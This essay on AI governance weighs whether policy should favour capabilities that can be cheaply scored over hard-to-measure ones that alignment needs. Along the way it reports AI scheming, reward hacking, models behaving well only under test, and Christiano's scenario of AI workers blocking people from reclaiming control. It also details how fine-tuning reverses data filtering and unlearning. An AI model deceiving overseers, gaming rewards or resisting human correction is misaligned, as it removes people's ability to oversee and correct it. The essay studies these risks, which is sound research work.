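# Whether governance can favour measurable AI capabilities over hard-to-measure ones that matter for alignment

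## What makes an AI capability measurable

Computers can check some of AI systems' work within seconds. Other work takes experts months to judge, and on some of it they never agree. A question for AI governance, the study of how companies and governments should steer the technology, is whether policy should favour the abilities that people can measure or the harder-to-measure ones on which the safety of advanced AI may depend. Some researchers would restrict certain abilities and promote others. Some would put the hard-to-measure abilities first, some would begin with safety research that people can check, and some would hold back AI capability as a whole.

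A developer might ask an AI system to fix a bug in a program that comes with a test suite, a set of small scripts that run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. The developer runs the suite on the repaired program and soon learns whether it passes. Anyone else who runs the suite gets the same result, and a failed repair does no harm because nobody is using the repaired version yet.

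The other task is to read a set of experiments on a new AI model and judge whether they show it to be safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the result an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). In the paper's example, ten research papers each supply evidence against scheming. The risk looks low if the ten are independent, but it is much higher if they all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, because an error in that theory would undermine all of them. A reviewer could check every paper, find no mistakes, and still approve a dangerous model. The developer can't safely test the assessment by releasing the model and watching, since the release could cause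 the catastrophe that the assessment is meant to prevent.

A capability is measurable if people can score its results cheaply and safely, and competent judges agree on the scores. Fixing a bug draws on a capability of this kind. Other capabilities, such as those used in judging experiments, are hard to measure because checking the results is too expensive, slow or dangerous, or because judges disagree about the results or can't understand them well enough to score them.

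Another pair of terms, crisp and fuzzy, describes tasks rather than abilities. Bowkis and colleagues, who take the idea from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum between the two. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria that experts agree on, while a fuzzy task lacks them. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to measure. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can label such pictures easily and at almost no cost. Measurement is harder on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more judges averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove the ones they share.

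Even whether an AI has fixed a bug is hard to measure fully, because a repair can pass every test and still leave the program broken on an input the tests don't cover. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) describes it as easy to verify that code passes a specific test but hard to verify that it fulfils its specification.

### How a check becomes a training signal

Developers use checks to train models as well as to control quality. In this method, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and the training process rewards the model for correct ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the method in detail.

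DeepSeek's engineers took a language model already trained on a large body of text and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, which varied because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A program then scored every answer by rule, comparing the final result of a mathematics problem with the known one and running code against a fixed set of test cases. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

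Next, the training algorithm compared each answer with the others in its group. It turned the answer's score, r, into an advantage, A:

A = (r − average score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits that keep any single update small. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The model therefore has to get a question right some of the time before it can learn from it. DeepSeek's engineers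 acknowledge this, noting that the earlier training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible candidate answers for the check to select.

They ran this cycle for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and scored about 5.3 million answers in total. At ten minutes per answer, human markers would have needed close to 900,000 hours. An automatic check makes that volume practical, and at that volume many small corrections add up to a large change in ability. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

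An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works without an answer key. People compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and scores the training answers in their place. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits verifiable rewards with removing the subjectivity of those preferences and the cost of collecting them. DeepSeek's engineers also avoided reward models on mathematics and code because, in their experience, long training against a reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the trained model finds answers that score well without being good.

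DeepSeek's researchers had no rule for scoring answers to general conversation and similar requests, so they trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had judged. In the final stage of training, they used these preference scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. They name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to construct, and they call extending their method to such tasks an open challenge.

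A bigger budget does not help measure a capability when competent judges disagree about the answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic checking program can then be right in every case, because a program that always returns the same verdict on the same answer must contradict some of the judges. If developers train on the judges' own verdicts instead, the disagreement adds noise to the training.

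### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalised this mechanism into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He starts from the difference in effort between doing a task and checking the result. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. A new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on, and the two tasks from the beginning differ greatly on them.

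| Property on Wei's list | Fixing a bug that a test suite checks | Judging whether experiments show a model to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the developers accept the suite | Experts may disagree |
| Checking takes seconds | Often | No quick check exists |
| People can check many solutions at once | Yes, with more computers | Only as many as there are qualified reviewers |
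| The check tracks quality closely | As closely as the tests cover the program | Reviewers may share the same blind spots |
| People can rank solutions by degree | Yes, by the share of tests passed | Hard, with no known true answer to compare against |

Wei supports the law with benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. He writes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years had the first four properties, and that AI has since solved most of them. This is limited support because, as Wei himself notes, a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. If researchers build benchmarks only from checkable tasks, the solved ones are good evidence that AI solves checkable tasks quickly, but poor evidence of how slowly it solves others. Wei also doesn't measure the proportional relationship the law states. The law is best read as a rule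 of thumb with a convincing mechanism.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy draws nearly the same conclusion from the history of computing. Programmers in the 1980s could automate whatever they could specify as a fixed procedure, such as bookkeeping, whereas AI developers can automate what they can verify. Karpathy's test is whether an AI system can practise the task, which requires an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). Where these conditions hold, progress is rapid and may go beyond the level of top experts. Elsewhere it is slower. He says this causes the "jagged" frontier, the uneven profile of models that excel at mathematics but lag in work that requires strategy or common sense.

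Karpathy writes that AI can still improve at unverifiable tasks, but only by imitating people or through generalisation, where skill learned on training tasks carries over to other tasks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a good deal from generalisation and thinks plenty of it is already visible, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on an interview with him. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that generalisation extends to the hardest cases. They concede that models write well, but argue that direct feedback explains this better than transfer from mathematics does, because people can judge writing reliably.

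One of Karpathy's examples of a verifiable task, the amount of time people spend watching videos, shows another limit. A platform can count those minutes exactly, and a system trained on the count will get better at raising it, but the count doesn't measure whether viewers are better off.

### What alignment work requires

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Most of the difficulty comes from the cases nobody can check. Engineers who want a more capable model can train it, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat, because the score is close to what they want to improve. Alignment researchers cannot safely test a powerful model by putting it where it could do serious harm. They rely instead on alignment proxies, which are measurements, such as the results of an honesty test, that they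 treat as evidence about alignment.

Somebody then has to interpret the proxies, which means deciding what good behaviour on an honesty test implies about behaviour elsewhere, and weigh the whole body of evidence, including hidden connections, as with the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues add the task of choosing which research directions deserve people and money. Jan Leike discusses "research taste" in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) and says that he and his colleagues at Anthropic may not know how to evaluate it reliably. He is not very worried, because he says such decisions take up only a small fraction of the time they spend on alignment research. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, goes further. His *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists philosophical competence in AI systems as necessary for safety research that relies on their help.

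In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith tries to explain why philosophy is harder to score than chemistry. He sorts research by the questions people ask when they evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they ask whether a metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or formal proof to rely on and must simply think about it, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement this way much weaker. He places a lot of alignment research in normal science and only some of it in the conceptual group, so alignment research and hard-to-measure work are not the same category.

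These lists record what experienced researchers expect it will take to align a system far more capable than people in all areas. None of them is based on a study of successful cases, because nobody has yet aligned such a system.

The AI capabilities that matter for alignment depend partly on what the researcher means by alignment. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) separates three concepts of it. Under task reliability, an AI system is aligned if its "locally measurable" behaviour matches what people want it to do. Someone who holds this view would ask for better instruction-following and fewer factual errors, and could score much of that. Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society, and addressing this calls for skills like those of a social scientist or an ethicist. Takeover avoidance concerns future systems that work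 towards ends people would reject and may conceal those ends. It calls for the ability to tell what a system is really optimising for when it may only be pretending to behave well.

The three concepts can conflict over a single improvement. Most people who care about reliability or misinformation would count it as progress if a model made fewer false statements. Jha and colleagues point out that researchers who worry about takeover may object to the same change, because it makes the model more competent without making it any safer. The definition above covers work nobody can check, so it leans towards takeover avoidance. A law that promoted "alignment-relevant abilities" would have no settled meaning until its drafters chose one of the three concepts.

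### Three meanings of "legible"

Writers on these subjects often use "legible" with different meanings. When they mean that somebody can score a result, "measurable" is the clearer word.

In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow the deployment of an AI system while the problem remains unsolved. He treats legibility as a matter of degree and uses it to argue about which problems researchers should work on.

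A third group applies the term "legibility" to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, known as the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines legible reasoning as reasoning that a typical person can follow without tools, in the language of the original question. A confused argument that heads in the wrong direction is still legible if a reader can follow it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an average legibility score from 0 to 4, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind currently use different definitions. This kind of legibility contributes to monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning.

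DeepSeek's experiment shows that a result can be measurable even when the reasoning behind it is difficult to follow. Its program could score every final answer, and the reward placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. The reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. When the engineers added a reward for keeping to one language, the text became more readable and performance dropped slightly. A problem can also be easy for a government minister to understand even though nobody knows how to score it, such as the risk that a model might behave well only during its tests. It is therefore clearer to describe results as measurable, problems as visible and reasoning as readable.

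### Three policies

The phrase "favouring measurable capabilities" hides a similar ambiguity, and here the choice of meaning changes what a government would actually do.

A government might allow AI systems only in uses where somebody can check the output. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how this could work in legal practice. A language model proposes each step of a legal analysis, and a formal verifier, a program that tests each step against a rigorous standard, accepts or rejects it. The article presents this only as a design for legal AI, but a regulator could turn it into a rule for the whole economy. Such a rule would restrict only how models are used, so a developer could still build a model with strong unmeasured abilities as long as nobody relied on them.

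A government might require developers to test a system before they build or release it. The effect of this rule depends on how regulators treat abilities that have no good test. If regulators allow those abilities untested, the rule burdens only the abilities that people understand best, which is close to the opposite of favouring measurable ones. If regulators withhold approval, they in effect ban all abilities that lack a good test, including any that alignment research needs.

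A government might also pay researchers to make hard-to-measure abilities measurable. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and thorough test cases make code nearly as easy to check. Cunningham expects checking to become easier in many other fields as language models get better at verification.

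Recent work suggests that building checkers is feasible but still takes skill. *Veritas* (2026) presents software that writes checkers for tasks that lack them. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench, its checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checkers more often accepted wrong ones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a checker that agrees with human judges as often as the judges agree with one another. An AI agent set to build such a checker reached 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, but it struggled to find the design decisions that brought the largest gains. Both projects deal with tasks that an AI agent carries out on a computer, and checking these is very different from judging whether a model is safe. To test research judgement, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using completed projects whose results appeared after the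 model's training data ends, so that examiners have answers the model was not trained on.

A rule that allowed only checkable uses of AI would stop developers from relying on a system's skill at weighing safety evidence. A testing requirement would either not cover that skill or block it, depending on how regulators treated skills that can't be tested. Public funding would go toward developing a test for it, and by Wei's reasoning a good test can also be used for training, so the skill could improve quickly. That would be good if the test measures the skill itself, but if it measures only what reviewers find convincing, developers will end up with models trained to convince reviewers.

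## The case for restricting some capabilities and promoting others

Under each of those policies, a government would sort AI capabilities by how well people can score them. It could instead sort them by their effect on danger, restricting those that add to it and funding those that help people cope with it. *Differential technology development* sets out the general principle of speeding up work that reduces catastrophic risks from technology and slowing down work that increases them. The order in which technologies arrive matters most, just as a vaccine does far more good if it exists before the disease spreads.

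The philosopher William MacAskill applies this principle to AI in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a January 2026 research note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He presents the note as work in progress, and in his summary of it in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) he says he is unsure whether the plan is technically feasible. The plan is still specific enough to examine in detail.

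### A narrow monopoly

Earlier plans for an international AI project, including MacAskill's own, usually put all frontier development inside the project, often by setting a threshold for training compute. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in a training run. MacAskill objects that such a threshold would stop companies from building the most helpful systems as well as the most dangerous ones.

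He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed the compute threshold and aim at certain dangerous capabilities. The AI would have to be able to meaningfully automate machine-learning research and engineering or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. A company could still train a very large model to forecast events or screen for cancer, and a university group could still study automated AI research with a small one.

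AI research heads the list because MacAskill expects that once AI systems can do all the work of improving AI, progress will become so fast that systems people can easily control soon give way to superintelligence they may not be able to control. Governments would have little time to deal with the other technologies arriving alongside it, and a company or country could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If he is right, the narrow monopoly would address a common cause of several dangers, though it would achieve much less if AI progress would be dangerously fast even with people doing the research.

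MacAskill describes two versions of the rule. In the stricter version, a company needs permission for any run above the threshold. It gets permission if the project trusts it, if it accepts oversight, and if it agrees not to try to meaningfully improve the automation of AI research. In the looser version, companies don't need permission, but it is illegal to make a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. MacAskill calls the looser version riskier. A developer might set out to build a good general programmer and end up with a good AI researcher. Without the overseers that the stricter version requires from the start, the dangerous model might already exist before anyone knew that its developer had broken the law.

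The international project could enforce either version by auditing a model's capabilities at regular intervals during training, or by placing its own supervisors inside the company. Offenders might lose the right to train further models, or go to jail. MacAskill thinks this is workable because few companies could afford a training run above the threshold, and they could still make large profits from permitted AI. He compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which governments enforce without a precise list of everything that counts as fraud. Critics can question whether courts would recognise the banned ability and whether companies would have so little reason to cheat.

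The plan has some political advantages over a general ban. Companies outside the project could keep doing advanced research and selling the results, so they would have less reason to fight it. Countries outside it would have access to many advanced systems, so they would have less reason to build a rival industry. The United States would even want its rival to have some abilities. For example, if AI can find treaties that leave both sides better off, the United States gains when its rival has that AI too.

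### Helpful abilities are mostly the harder ones to score

The other half of the plan is to fund AI abilities that help governments, companies and the public respond to rapid AI progress. MacAskill names five, which he suggests calling "artificial wisdom". They differ a great deal in how easy they are to measure. He doesn't rank them this way, but the table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to score.

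| Helpful ability | What people could score | What they would struggle to score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Probabilities for events that soon either happen or don't | Forecasts for decades ahead, and the choice of what to forecast |
| Rapid tuition | What learners know afterwards, compared with a control group | Whether decision-makers learned what they turned out to need |
| Help with trades and treaties | Gains in mock negotiations with known payoffs | Whether a real treaty beats the one the parties would have signed anyway |
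| Policy analysis | The predicted effects of a policy that a government adopts | The effects of the policies it rejects, and whether a better one went unmentioned |
| Ethical deliberation | Predictions of what voters would say they prefer | Whether the moral reasoning is any good |

Much of what Carlsmith would restrict is easier to score than most of what he would promote. Engineers can time a training program before and after an AI system rewrites it, and they can check whether a new method lowers a model's error rate. Chip designers can estimate a design's speed and power use in simulation. Choosing which research question to pursue is harder to score, but a great deal of AI research is what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work. Almost everyone also wants to restrict pathogen design, which is hard to measure because nobody can safely test whether a new pathogen works.

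Safety and measurability are therefore different criteria, and they conflict over automated AI research, the case that worries MacAskill most. A government that favoured measurable capabilities would promote that research and neglect most of his helpful list. Developers who follow the market may do much the same, since by Wei's reasoning they can train most easily on whatever they can check. This is a good argument for subsidies, because the abilities on the list probably won't arrive early without them, but it is also a reason to expect the subsidies to work slowly. MacAskill hopes for narrow superintelligence in these fields before more general systems arrive, "just as" AI already has it in chess and Go. But the rules of chess and Go settle who won, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. Of the fields on the list, only forecasting comes close to that, and forecasters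 have to wait to learn whether they were right.

### Restricting a combination instead of an ability

Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the gravest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. He would prevent developers from combining all three and encourage them to build what he calls tool AI, which people can keep under control.

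Aguirre's examples show that many kinds of AI would still be allowed. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, is extremely capable, but only at Go. Systems with two of these properties are more useful and need more care. They include self-driving cars and a highly capable general "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action itself. Aguirre would also let developers combine limited components into a system that is both general and capable, provided that people can follow and control what it does.

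Aguirre relies on liability first, because regulation takes time. Anyone who builds or operates a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm even if nobody could show that they were careless. In some cases they would also face personal criminal liability. A developer could qualify for ordinary fault-based liability instead by making a safety case, a documented argument that the system is weak, narrow, passive or otherwise controllable. Licences would follow, with requirements that rise with capability. At the highest level, a developer would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety before starting to build. As a backstop, Aguirre wants hard caps on compute, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP for the total that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. He concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is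 only a proxy for risk, and that the caps may have to be lowered as algorithms improve.

His test doesn't depend on measurability. A passive system that weighs evidence about another model's safety could qualify as tool AI no matter how hard its judgements are to score, because a person would still decide what to do with them. This makes his test better for alignment research than a rule that permits only checkable uses.

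But removing autonomy involves trade-offs. In his essay on capability restraint, Joe Carlsmith agrees that people think too much about AI capability as a single scale, and that narrower or less agentic systems might bring many of the benefits of dangerous ones. However, he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than advocates of strategies like Aguirre's tend to hope. He doesn't work through an example there, but alignment research is one. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and slow, so he wants AI systems to take over much of the work. A system that could run a research programme for weeks would be capable, fairly general and autonomous. Without the autonomy, a person would have to direct it and read its results at every stage, so the shortage of human researchers would again limit progress.

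Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without artificial general intelligence, and calls that "a real cost". But he argues that people can wait and get most of the benefits later, whereas a catastrophe can't be undone. Carlsmith replies in a footnote that relying on tool AI makes more sense as a temporary stage than as a permanent arrangement. He argues that governments would find permanent limits hard to sustain and perhaps dangerous to enforce, and that giving up the main benefits of superintelligence for ever could itself be catastrophic. Aguirre doesn't insist on permanent limits either, since he leaves open the possibility of building controllable general AI one day. They disagree about how much people would lose in the meantime, which nobody has measured.

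### Keeping an ability out of a model

Both plans assume that a developer can build a model without a certain ability and that the model won't gain it later. One risk MacAskill lists for his own approach is that a third party might fine-tune a permitted model, training it briefly on new data, until it could do something prohibited.

The technical name for this problem is capability control. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as setting limits on what a model can do that hold even when someone deliberately tries to get past them. Capability control is supposed to work in any context, whereas the paper describes alignment as dependent on context. A question about poisons may be reasonable from a toxicology student and alarming from someone else, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational.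 The paper also distinguishes removing an ability from suppressing it, since a model that refuses to explain how to make a virus deadlier may still be able to explain it.

Developers can apply controls at three layers:

- **Data.** They leave certain material out of the training text, so that the model never learns from it. This requires finding nearly all of the relevant material, and nobody has a reliable way to trace an ability back to the text that produced it.
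- **Learning.** They train the model to refuse, or apply "unlearning" methods meant to erase what it has learned. These tolerate an incomplete list of the offending material, but they often leave traces from which the ability can return.
- **System.** They put filters and access rules around the finished model. A rule that blocks a model from operating a bank account can give a firm guarantee, which training cannot.

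System-level filters offer no protection once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then run the model without the filters. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights themselves, so they remain in the published model, but attackers can often reverse them with a little fine-tuning. The remaining option is to control what goes into the training data.

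In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how much filtering training data can weaken a chosen capability. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show truly dangerous abilities. A classifier marked medical tokens (words or pieces of words) in the data, and training skipped them. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. Removing whole documents instead gave a factor of only about 30. Filtered models did little better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

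These figures show how little medicine the model learned, but the results on how hard it would be to teach it some are less reassuring. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) fine-tuned several models on medical papers and counted the tokens each needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about one billion parameters, trained without medical documents, needed 0.10 million tokens. Adding a standard unlearning method after training raised this to 0.15 million, and filtering by token instead of by document raised it to 0.23 million.

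Their own method interrupted the original training every 50 steps to take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, adjusting the weights to predict that text worse. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, more than 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. The multiple was only about three for their smallest model, so the defence seems to strengthen with model size, at least over the range they tried. Performance in biology, a neighbouring subject, fell somewhat, and general ability hardly changed.

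Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion tokens for the largest. Measured by how well the model predicted medical papers, the attacker undid the best defence with about one ten-thousandth of the original training data. But predicting medical papers is easier than practising medicine, and on medical questions the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered one even after a longer attack. Still, a government shouldn't count on any of these methods to keep an ability out of a published model if a determined group has the right data.

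Some developers of biological AI models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can restore some of the worrying abilities. The paper also mentions a technique that produces two models from one training process, one with the dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. That would suit MacAskill's plan well, since the international project could keep the first and companies could sell the second.

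AI research is a much less promising target than virology. Glarou and Jaggi limit their method to abilities that a model can acquire only from data about a particular domain, and AI research probably isn't one of them. AI research draws on programming, mathematics and general reasoning, which developers want in nearly every product. A developer could filter out every paper on machine learning and still have a model with most of the necessary skills, and Siddiqui and colleagues warn that large models may be able to rebuild a missing ability from harmless parts. Filtering out the programming as well would ruin the product. This argument is strong but untested, because none of these experiments tried to remove skill at AI research.

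Siddiqui and colleagues reply that removal is not futile, because it raises attackers' costs and most attackers have limited money and skill. That is a fair argument about would-be bioterrorists. But those most likely to want automated AI research are well-funded AI companies, and a twentyfold increase in a tiny bill wouldn't deter them. MacAskill most wants to restrict this ability, but to do so he has to rely much more on his audits and penalties than on changes to the model.

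### Paying for the helpful abilities

MacAskill suggests four ways for governments to encourage the abilities on his helpful list. They can give grants or subsidies to companies that work on them, award prizes to companies that succeed, build the systems themselves within the international project, or make advance market commitments. In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set amount for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a standard written into the contract. The government pays nothing if nobody succeeds, and developers know before they invest how much they will be paid if they do. How well this works depends on the standard. MacAskill suggests technical benchmarks but doesn't draft a contract, so the terms and figures below are only an illustration.

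Suppose a government wants a system that forecasts political, economic and technological events up to a year ahead, and promises $100 million for three years' access to one. To qualify, a developer must first hand over a finished system. An independent panel then writes 500 questions, each with a closing date and a named public source that will settle the answer. For example, one question might be whether any AI model will exceed a certain score on a particular test by June. Developers can't train their systems on the answers because the answers don't exist yet.

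The panel could score each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower is better. The rule rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the system states p, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

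The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Overstating confidence or hedging toward the middle makes the expected score worse.

A low score might only mean that the questions were easy, so the contract should compare the system with good human forecasters on the same questions. The contract might require the system to beat their average by 0.03. If the difference on a single question typically varies by about 0.2, the standard error over 500 independent questions is 0.2 ÷ √500, or about 0.009, so luck alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.03. The questions won't be fully independent, because one war or recession could settle dozens of them, so the panel should spread them over many subjects and perhaps ask more. The government would pay $40 million when the system first passes and $30 million after each of the next two years if it passes again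 on new questions.

Even this contract would achieve less than it seems to. A system that does well a year ahead may do badly ten years ahead, or on the unprecedented events that worry governments most. A developer might also win by training a larger general model, which would be better at AI research too. So the contract would also have to require the system to pass MacAskill's capability audit, or the government could end up paying for the ability it had restricted.

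The same contract would be hard to write for a system that does ethical deliberation. MacAskill's example of a question for such a system is digital sentience, or whether some AI systems have experiences that matter morally. There is no date by which that question will be settled, and no public source will publish the answer. The government could ask a panel of philosophers to grade the system's reasoning, but a different panel might choose a different winner, and with 100 million dollars at stake, developers would train their systems to please whichever panel they faced.

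A government contract could set measurable requirements for some parts of ethical deliberation. MacAskill's description of ethical deliberation includes quickly combining the preferences of a large population, and the government could test that by comparing the system's predictions with what a representative sample of citizens says after a week of discussion. It could also check whether the system states each side's argument in terms that its supporters accept. However, a developer might pass both tests with a system that reports opinions accurately but reasons about them badly.

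Prizes have the same problem, because someone still has to decide who won. Grants and direct building are easier to use here, since a government can fund a team based on its past work and proposed methods without a test for the finished product. Officials still have to judge whether the work is going well without an answer key, but they can change course each year and don't owe a large sum to whoever passes one fixed test. A government that wanted everything on MacAskill's list would do best to buy forecasting by contract and fund ethical deliberation through grants. It should also set the grant money aside from the start, because the forecasting teams will have scores to show at every budget review and the ethics teams may not.

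## The case that hard-to-measure capabilities should come first

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, described a broad worry about measurement in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought machine learning would make people far better at getting what they can measure, while the other things they care about gradually lost out. A budget that drifts toward teams with measurable results is a small example. Someone who shares this worry has a reason to reverse the usual order and work first on the capabilities that are hard to measure.

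### Getting what people can measure

In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice can't learn by trial and error, because no result shows which attempts helped. Likewise, trial and error is better at teaching someone how to lower the number of reported crimes than how to prevent crime, and how to raise people's reported satisfaction with their lives than how to help them live well. Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because a training process can try vastly more strategies than a person can.

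People would keep using measurable stand-ins for what they want, and this would work for a while. A police force with powerful AI might at first reduce complaints by preventing crime, but later by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano expects people to notice such problems early on and fix the measures. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand that job to AI systems also trained by trial and error. He doubts that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for some time. A country that slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily.

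Christiano supports this with argument rather than data, and says none of the concerns are new. Researchers were still citing the essay in 2026, though some readers have found this part of it vague. Sceptics have pointed out that companies have chased profit for generations, and that people have corrected many of the worst results by changing the rules. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a reason to think that correction could stop working. Once people have delegated most work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back. Earlier governments faced no such obstacle when they changed a school's targets or a company's duties. His warning is therefore more convincing about a world that already depends on AI for most of its work than about the period before then.

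### When a bonus does harm

Economists had studied a version of this problem long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

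In the model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can score only some of them. The employer sees the scores, which contain random errors, but not how the worker divides the effort. The worker's pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the score. Most of the results also depend on effort on one task making effort on another more of a burden. The worker doesn't dislike all work, and will do a certain amount for the fixed wage alone.

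Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory employs a researcher whose job has two parts. Raising a benchmark result is scored, and thinking about what the benchmark misses is not. One more unit of scored work is worth $60 to the laboratory, and one more unit of unscored work is worth $100. Each extra unit of scored work takes 0.6 units away from the unscored part. If the score contains no error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best bonus per unit as

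bonus = 60 − (0.6 × 100) = 0

The extra scored work brings in $60 but displaces $60 of unscored work, so the laboratory gains nothing by paying for it. If it displaced only 0.3 units of unscored work, the best bonus would be $30. If it instead made the unscored work easier, so that the researcher did 0.2 units more of it, the best bonus would be $80, which is more than the scored work is worth alone. Errors in the score make both bonuses smaller if the researcher dislikes risk, because the laboratory has to compensate the researcher for pay that depends partly on luck.

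The result is more extreme when the researcher can swap an hour of one kind of work for an hour of the other. Say the researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week and will split them evenly if the laboratory asks. A bonus of even $1 per scored hour then makes it worth spending all 40 hours on the scored part. If the project is worthless without the unscored part, the bonus leaves the laboratory with nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus in such a case is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner could easily pay extra for finishing on time, but can't measure attention to detail, and may do better with a flat fee.

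Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting the job as a remedy. One worker takes all the tasks that are easy to score and earns large bonuses, while another takes the rest and earns small ones. In AI policy, this might mean funding hard-to-measure safety research at a separate institution where nobody's salary depends on benchmark results. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks, because the same worker decides how quickly and how carefully to make a product. AI developers face a similar difficulty, since the training that makes a model more capable also affects how it behaves.

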